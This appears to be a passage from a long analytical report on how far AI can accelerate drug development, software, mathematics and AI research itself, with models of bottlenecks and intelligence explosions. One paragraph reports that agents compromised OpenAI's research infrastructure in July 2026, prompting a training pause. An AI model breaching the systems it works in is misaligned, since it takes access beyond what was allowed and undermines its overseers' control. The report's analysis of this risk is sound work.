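The FDA has already shortened some reviews. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would cut review from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for drugs that met national priorities. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers have won approval, several of them at least eight months sooner. Saving eight months makes the 117-month process 1.07 times as fast. Critics suspected the government of favouring companies that had agreed to its demands, for example on prices. Reuters reported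 in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department says the programme is continuing.

Fast reviews also need staff. The FDA had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after many employees left the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

The most ambitious US effort is SURPASS, a five-year programme to fund trials without separate phases, in which researchers analyse data as they arrive. Its manager said in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) that the programme could aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and the time by half or more. These are goals, and the programme began only in September 2026. The three trial phases take 70 months on average, and halving that would make the whole process 1.4 times as fast.

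### Faster and better laboratory tests

The FDA is also reducing animal testing. Companies have usually tested small-molecule drugs in two species, but the agency now accepts one species or other methods in some cases. One alternative is a chip lined with living human cells. In 2022 the company Emulate reported that its liver chips had identified 87% of a set of drugs that harmed patients' livers after passing animal tests, with no false alarms. The study covered only 27 drugs, and Emulate sells the chips. If the result holds for new drugs, the main benefit would probably be fewer failures in trials, since the chips don't shorten the trials.

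Other companies are redesigning their laboratories around AI. Capable, a San Francisco startup that Blekhman describes, announced that it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own mouse facility, got its procedures approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman counts only one of the laboratory's six parts, drug design, as AI, although another is machine learning infrastructure. The other four make compounds, check their quality and test them in cells and mice.

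A laboratory can measure how much of a drug reaches a mouse's blood within a day, but testing whether months of treatment are safe takes months. In the model from Paul's group, improving hits and leads takes three and a half years. If laboratories like this reduced that to almost nothing, developing a drug would still take about 10 years instead of 13.5.

### How much could AI speed up biomedical research?

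*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how much AI could speed up whole research projects. It divides a project into nine tasks. Eight are cognitive, such as reading the literature, designing experiments and publishing, and the ninth, carrying out the experiments, is physical.

They then collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications, which fell into a low and a high cluster. Based on these, they chose a speedup factor of 2 for current AI on both cognitive and physical tasks, and factors of 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical tasks for future AI. As in Amdahl's law, some of the time, such as waiting for cells to grow, stays fixed however good the AI is.

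Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, 3 of which are fixed. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Experiments at normal speed | 2 times as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at normal speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Current AI would thus make the project 1.8 times as fast, and the future AI would make it 10 times as fast. With the future AI, the three fixed months would take up 83% of the shortened project.

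The researchers also surveyed eight biomedical scientists who had led published projects. The scientists were given speedup estimates of 100 and 25 times and rated whether these were plausible for their own projects. Seven of the eight thought the estimates too high for generating hypotheses and for carrying out experiments, as did all seven who answered about designing experiments. They were more open to large gains in ethics approval and in writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

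The high speed-up factors come from favourable cases. In one, an AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours. In another, a robot did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, largely because it worked around the clock on 16 samples at a time. Neither example shows how much sooner a whole project would finish. But the review covers publications only up to March 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The researchers also left out the possibility that better predictions or simulations could make many experiments unnecessary.

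A bigger problem is that the cognitive tasks include a lot of waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days between a paper's first appearance online and its journal publication. One study they cite found that peer review took 17 weeks, though reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. If 6 of the 24 cognitive months are waiting time that AI does not shorten, the project takes 9.5 months even with the highest factors, and the speedup falls from 10 to 3.8. Some of that waiting may not matter, because other scientists can start using a result as soon as it is online.

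## What happened when AI took over coding and discovery tasks, 2025–2026

Software and mathematics need no patients or cell cultures, so AI can take over more of the work there than in drug development. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the codebase at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a large study of other programmers, those who adopted AI tools wrote about 17 times as much code as before but released only about 30% more software. AI has also proved major theorems and found thousands of security flaws, but so far people have fixed only a small share of the flaws.

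### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

The figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without constant instructions.

| Company | Figure | Limits as a measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Leaves out how much time this saved |
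| Anthropic | Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Counts lines, however useful they are |
| Anthropic | In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff estimated that AI let them produce 4 times as much | Self-estimate |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026 | Counts running time, including time spent on dead ends |
| OpenAI | More experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025 | Computing power also grew a lot |

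AI could write 80% of the code without speeding up a project, if programmers spend as much time instructing and correcting an agent as they used to spend writing that code. Programmers can also badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic finds its staff's estimate of their own gain plausible, though it expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

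People still make most of the important choices. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text that agents produce. This is weak evidence on its own, because even an important decision takes few words. But people also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments that it picked because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

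Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people still have a lot to check.

Safety problems can also delay research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, new security rules for its Astra models cut the computing power used for experiments with them by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so total use hardly fell.

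### What eight times the code implies for research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff do if they write eight times as much code. Colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions and with his conclusion.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The simplest model is:

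research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Code and other work may be stronger complements than this, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the simple model and lower for stronger complements. One might expect a lower elasticity to give a much smaller gain, but Kwa found that it makes little difference:

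| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the first row, coding falls from 50% to 17% of researchers' time, so they must code 23 times as fast to write eight times as much code. Other work rises from 50% to 83% of their time, so they do about 1.7 times as much of it.

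In the extreme case, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. Even if coding were instant, a researcher could then finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. If the amount of code rose eightfold, researchers would be writing at least four times as much code per project, and the extra code would add nothing.

AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, programmers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which gives a research gain of 2.1 in the simple model. Researchers may also write code that is barely worth having because writing it has become easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

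The estimate depends heavily on the share of time spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes half, which is roughly what people find reasonable when asked. If it was a quarter, the simple model gives 8^0.25, or only about 1.7. But the model also assumes that AI does not speed up the other work, which is probably too pessimistic.

Overall AI progress would speed up by less than each researcher does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress depends on labour raised to the power of 0.55 and computing resources raised to the power of 0.45. With the same computing resources, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would make progress 1.77 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

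### Code written and software released

The best evidence on how far extra code leads to extra products comes from outside the AI companies. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records to determine when developers first used each of three kinds of AI coding tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

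The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same week would have been misleading, because many of the non-adopters probably used AI privately. As a check, the study applied the same method to coding tools without AI and found no similar effect. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

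| Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that arrives at each stage and the human effort there. Suppose 1% more incoming code at first raises a stage's output by 0.5%. At that elasticity, even unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26%, unless people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

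Kwa considers an elasticity this low implausible for Anthropic. At 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, but the results are still in tension. Kwa assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is the best use of their time, while the developers on GitHub wrote a lot of code that had little effect on what they released. If Anthropic's staff do the same, Kwa's estimate is too high.

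Releases are a crude measure too. A release with ten new features counts the same as one that fixes a typo, and code for an experiment at an AI company may never be released. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues measured both how many new apps were released and how much people used them. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find the good ones.

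### Discovery rates up to August 2026

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* compares public records of discoveries before and after January 2026. It found a sharp rise in discoveries of security vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
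| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

At that pace, OpenSSL would reach about 66 for the full year, 11 times its 2025 total. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The link to AI is less clear for Microsoft, since only 1.3% of its records credit AI.

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed grew by 45%, according to figures METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck. Many of the new flaws may be of little use to attackers. But attacks often come months or years after disclosure, and by September Google Threat Intelligence Group had concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation too.

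METR found some acceleration in mathematics, though it is harder to measure. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. New combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but nobody knows how many contain important results.

None of seven series tracking optimisation, meaning improvements to the efficiency or performance of algorithms, clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and none of the gain was credited to AI. AI made five contributions to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but they account for little of the total progress. These series are direct evidence on whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is likely. But METR points out that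 AI companies may be making optimisation discoveries and keeping them secret.

### Why cheap checks help

Vulnerabilities and proofs are quicker to check than most research results. A researcher can run an attack and see whether it works, and a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. An AI system can therefore try thousands of ideas and discard the failures without taking up a person's time. It takes longer to judge whether an app is worth using or a research direction is worth pursuing.

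Easy checks are not enough on their own. Timing a program is also easy, but the speed records hardly moved, possibly because people had already found most of the simple improvements. When Anthropic asked Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. That program had a lot of room for improvement, whereas training in METR's contest had already become about 700 times faster since 2019.

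One of METR's seven flat series, the matrix multiplication exponent, has since changed completely. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. If it is 2.25, doubling the number of rows and columns in large tables multiplies the work by about 2^2.25, or 4.8. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, so the same doubling multiplies the work by 8.

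| Year | Best proved exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

The six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by 0.0024 in total. Two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI then lowered it by about 50 times as much, first to below 2.258 on September 24 and then to 2.25 on October 2. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon re-proved the October result in a more general form, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which would make the exponent exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The company reports that it has formalised this proof in Lean.

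How low the exponent of matrix multiplication can go had been an open question for more than fifty years. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's answer won't make computers faster, because it concerns how the work grows for very large matrices, not practical programs. METR counted the exponent as an optimisation record, but it is more like the mathematics series because progress on it consists of proofs. It provides little evidence about whether the other six series have sped up since August.

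AI proved other major theorems in the same year. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the number can grow at least as fast as n^1.014, faster than Erdős conjectured. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the result the first AI proof that would probably have been published in the field's top journal if people had found it without AI.

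Around August 1, OpenAI released more results. One concerned a quantum computing problem that Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, remembers spending a couple of years on as a graduate student.

Reading all this is also becoming a limit. OpenAI's November paper included a result on checking whether all the items in a list are different, a problem open since the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at the company noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof. Proofs that nobody has translated into Lean still need careful readers. In October OpenAI withdrew three such papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

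Ordinary academic research had changed much less by the end of 2025. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed about 70,000 arXiv papers and found no clear rise in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. The number of papers per author was also roughly flat when credit was split among co-authors. Brand also had an AI model check 4,800 proofs. It found at least as many errors in the 2025 proofs as in earlier ones, so many mathematicians were apparently not yet using AI even to check their work. Most of this research predates the jump in combinatorics papers and the large AI proofs of 2026.

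### From finding flaws to fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a month later that finding flaws no longer limited progress. The limit was now how fast people could verify, report and fix them. These are its figures for serious flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain:

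| Serious flaws, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the flaws were reported without prior checks, at maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

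By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher.

Part of the delay comes from sorting the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% serious. Only one of the five flaws the model reported in cURL was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that Anthropic's published records gave inconsistent counts of fixed flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company had released too few details for outsiders to judge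 its claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Even after these corrections, the public records contain a large number of real flaws.

Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they control. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that open-source software mainly lacks maintainers with time to check reports and approve changes, rather than ways to write patches. Anthropic plans to shift more of its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

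Patches can also cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. That month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, possibly because companies and agencies had installed patches in a hurry.

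## Do the historical cases carry over to AI research?

The argument from history is that automating some stages of AI research, such as coding, will mostly shift the bottleneck to the stages that still depend on people or on experiments that take a fixed time. AI progress will therefore speed up far less than the automated work does.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work AI leaves for people. Under Amdahl's law, doing half of the work instantly doubles the overall speed, and doing 99% of it instantly makes the whole process 100 times as fast. The older tools also could not take over the next stage of research. A screening robot will never run a clinical trial, but an AI system that writes code may learn to plan experiments.

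### Why the pattern might repeat

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI speeds up AI research, but that friction will keep the gains from compounding. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together.

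Lambert gives an example in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. When Lambert's team trained the model Tülu 3, a small set of instruction-following examples also made it better at mathematics. Lambert considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving one score.

An earlier attempt at automation within AI research also disappointed. During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected a field called AutoML to automate the choice of a model's structure and settings, but it never changed Lambert's job. AutoML is a closer precedent than drug screening, but it mostly searched among options that people had defined. Today's agents write the code and run the experiments, so AutoML's failure is fairly weak evidence about them.

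Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a related argument in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody takes responsibility for. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work. If so, doing them instantly would make a project only 1.5 times as fast.

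Narayanan also expects AI to do much better on tasks with checkable results, such as making a model cheaper to run, than on creative work. AI has since found proofs that surprised mathematicians, so it can come up with new ideas when a proof is easy to check. It is less clear how well AI can choose a research direction whose value takes months to judge.

Some of Narayanan's other arguments are about what happens after AI research speeds up. Factory owners took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to need decades to adapt to AI. Narayanan adds that even an AI that builds its own successor would have to wait for clinical trials before it could cure cancer. Both points could be right even if AI companies start to improve their models ten times as fast. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research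 is not enough to produce superintelligence.

The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economic growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Jones is writing about the whole economy, but the reasoning fits any process with several necessary steps.

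### How AI research differs

AI researchers don't need patients for their experiments, and they usually don't need a regulator's approval. They can test a change to a small model within hours or days. AI also helps with many stages of the research at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

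The most important difference is that AI research produces better AI researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains why this matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI improves AI software, without more hardware.

The simplest example assumes that AI can already do all of the research. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. The next doubling takes more than two papers because the easiest ideas are gone, but two researchers are now writing papers.

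The first two columns of months below are based on Eth and Davidson's numbers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one column and 1.5 times as many in the other. The final column adds a month of waiting to each doubling, such as for a training run.

| Doubling | Months if papers needed triple | Months if papers needed rise by half | The same with a month's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
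| First | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 10.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If it requires only one and a half times as many, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Real progress would run into physical limits before then.

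If each month-long wait brings one doubling, progress becomes at most three times as fast as at the start. Amdahl's law again limits the speedup, but one doubling a month would still make the software about 4,000 times as efficient within a year. Progress could be faster if each wait brought more than one doubling.

### Four frictions and the evidence on them

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent such an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. They think AI could overcome these frictions, but describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. The paper's 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

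Researchers measure diminishing returns by estimating how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, fully automated research accelerates, and if it is below 1, research slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last at the average of these estimates. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

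The uncertainty is large enough to reverse this result. For two of the three areas, the 90% ranges extend down to about 0.7 and 0.4. At 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so gains attributed to researchers may have come partly from better hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including those would raise the figure.

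Experiments also need computing power. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they must.

Small experiments play much the same role in AI research as laboratory tests do in drug research, and how well they predict later results also varies. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models a lot and small models relatively little, so a team that tested it only at a small scale might have dropped it.

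AI companies can at least measure this problem better than drug companies, which never try rejected compounds in patients. An AI company can occasionally try a rejected idea in a larger model. This is expensive but takes weeks or months instead of a decade.

The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies can train models on their own successful attempts. This works less well in fields like biology, where checking an answer may require a slow experiment. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

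Training runs are the closest thing in AI research to clinical trials, since the largest can take three months or more, but companies have more control over how long training takes. Eth and Davidson give the example of software that makes training 30 times as efficient. A company could use it to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. The company could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

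Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens if the time per AI generation cannot fall below some minimum. Progress can still accelerate, because each generation may bring a larger improvement than the last. But it cannot become infinitely fast within a finite time, however large the improvements are. For practical purposes, the length of the minimum matters more, since society has much less time to react if a generation takes a week than if it takes a year.

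### AI research compared with the earlier cases

The table below compares AI research with the main historical cases. The entries are rough, and the figure of one half for coding is an assumption about how much of researchers' time it took before AI, since nobody has measured that share well.

| Case | Automated stage's share of the work | Unavoidable waiting | How well early tests predict the result | Outside approval | Does the output improve the tool? |
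|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Large, but checking still takes about half | 3–5 months in the factory | Well for single blocks, less well for whole chips | Rarely | Yes, but weakly |
| Drug screening | About 1 year of 13.5 | Years of trials | Poorly for many diseases | Yes | No |
| Genome sequencing | Small for a new drug, large for a diagnosis | Years for a drug, little for a diagnosis | Fairly well for single-gene diseases, poorly for common ones | For drugs | Somewhat, since more genomes help interpret each one |
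| Protein crystallography | Most steps for easy proteins | Often weeks for crystals | Poorly, since many purified proteins give no usable crystals | No | Not at the time |
| AI drug candidates | Up to 4.5 years of 13.5 | Years of trials | Well for safety so far, unproven for benefit | Yes | Somewhat, through new data |
| AI research | Perhaps half for coding, with other tasks following | 3 months or more for the largest training runs | Well for some measures, uncertain for new ideas | Rarely | Yes, directly |

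The drug cases are poor guides to how long AI research has to take. If a drug needs seven years of trials and review, no improvement in the laboratory can bring it to patients in less than seven years. AI research has no fixed delay nearly that long.

The historical cases are better guides to what happens when researchers rely on a poor test. An AI company could run thousands of small experiments, pick the change that worked best and find that it does not improve a large model, much as drug companies picked compounds that bound tightly to a protein but then failed in patients.

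Chip design is the closest match to AI research overall. It doesn't require testing on patients, the design tools automated a large part of the work, and the finished chips made those tools run faster.

### Why better chips did not make chip progress accelerate

Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff of a feedback loop between computers and chip design. Suppose AI researchers running on computers do all the work of improving chips, and they need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite in the model after four years.

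In reality, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. One reason is that computers did only part of the work. Suppose a generation of chips takes 24 months, with 6 months of computer calculations and 18 months of human decisions and factory work:

| Generation | Months if computers do everything | Months if computers do a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 21 |
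| Third | 6 | 19.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 18.8 |
| Eventual limit | 0 | 18 |

The loop exists in both columns, but in the second it speeds up progress by a factor of at most 1.33. The work also grew with each generation, and faster computers alone were not enough to maintain the old pace, so companies needed more and more researchers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect has been much too weak for progress to accelerate without more researchers.

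The chip loop was weak because chips could not do most of the research themselves, even though returns on that research were excellent. Davidson has estimated that each time total spending on hardware research doubled, the price of computing halved about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. Eth and Davidson warn that these figures may be somewhat too high, but even a much lower figure would be above 1, the level above which a technology that does all of its own research accelerates.

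AI systems can do a growing share of the work of improving AI, which weakens the case against an explosion in AI progress. A company can also put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first, sometimes in a new factory.

Each generation of chips took more work to design than the last, which is a more worrying precedent for people who expect an explosion. New AI models may need larger experiments, more safety tests and tighter security than the models they replace. Chip companies also used most of their productivity gains to design bigger chips rather than to finish the same chips sooner. An AI company might use faster research to attempt more ambitious models. The time between models would then shrink less than the improvement in each one would suggest.

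A very powerful feedback effect can also change the wider economy only modestly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

If AI takes over hardware research as well, the old chip loop could become much stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for the production of more chips alone. These estimates are judgements that assume AI research has already been automated. The two hardware loops would probably be slower than the software loop because they depend on factories.

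### Partial and full automation

People did at least one necessary stage of the research in every historical case, so the cases provide evidence about partial automation but cannot show what happens when machines do every stage.

Even before that point, the last few tasks matter enormously. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. If a company has unlimited AI labour for the other tasks, its people can concentrate on the ones that remain. The most research it can then do, compared with having only people, is:

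maximum research = 1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when the tasks are stronger complements. When σ is zero, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 370 times |
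| 99% | 100 times | 460 times | 130,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software, though their figure measures something slightly different. In every column, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit at least tenfold. Experience with automating a tenth or half of a process is therefore a poor guide to the effect of automating almost all of it.

These are upper limits, and a company needs a great deal of AI labour to get near them. With a fixed amount of hardware, automating more tasks leaves less computing power for each one. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion can happen only if AI's ability to do the remaining tasks grows fast enough and its running costs fall fast enough.

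Tadepalli estimates the strength of each effect from recent AI progress, with 1 as the level needed for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for the growing range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The second is so close to 1 that an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the true odds may be lower. It also assumes that AI never quite automates everything, which could make the 49% figure too low.

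*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to unlimited growth within six years. The result depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks at the assumed speed, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

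So far, AI research looks more like the historical cases. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate without more people or hardware only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9% per point. The calculation is rough, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

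Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will be able to do the whole job. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research without any human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. Lambert does not expect AI to replace top researchers soon.

In a comment on Lambert's 2025 article, a reader who thinks an explosion is likely predicted that AI that only automates coding would make AI research about three times as fast. The reader thought much larger gains would require AI that also does the messy work with data and finds new approaches, which are the tasks Lambert considers hardest. Lambert's examples are good reasons to expect full automation to take longer, but they provide little evidence about what would happen after it.

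### How many AI researchers can work at once

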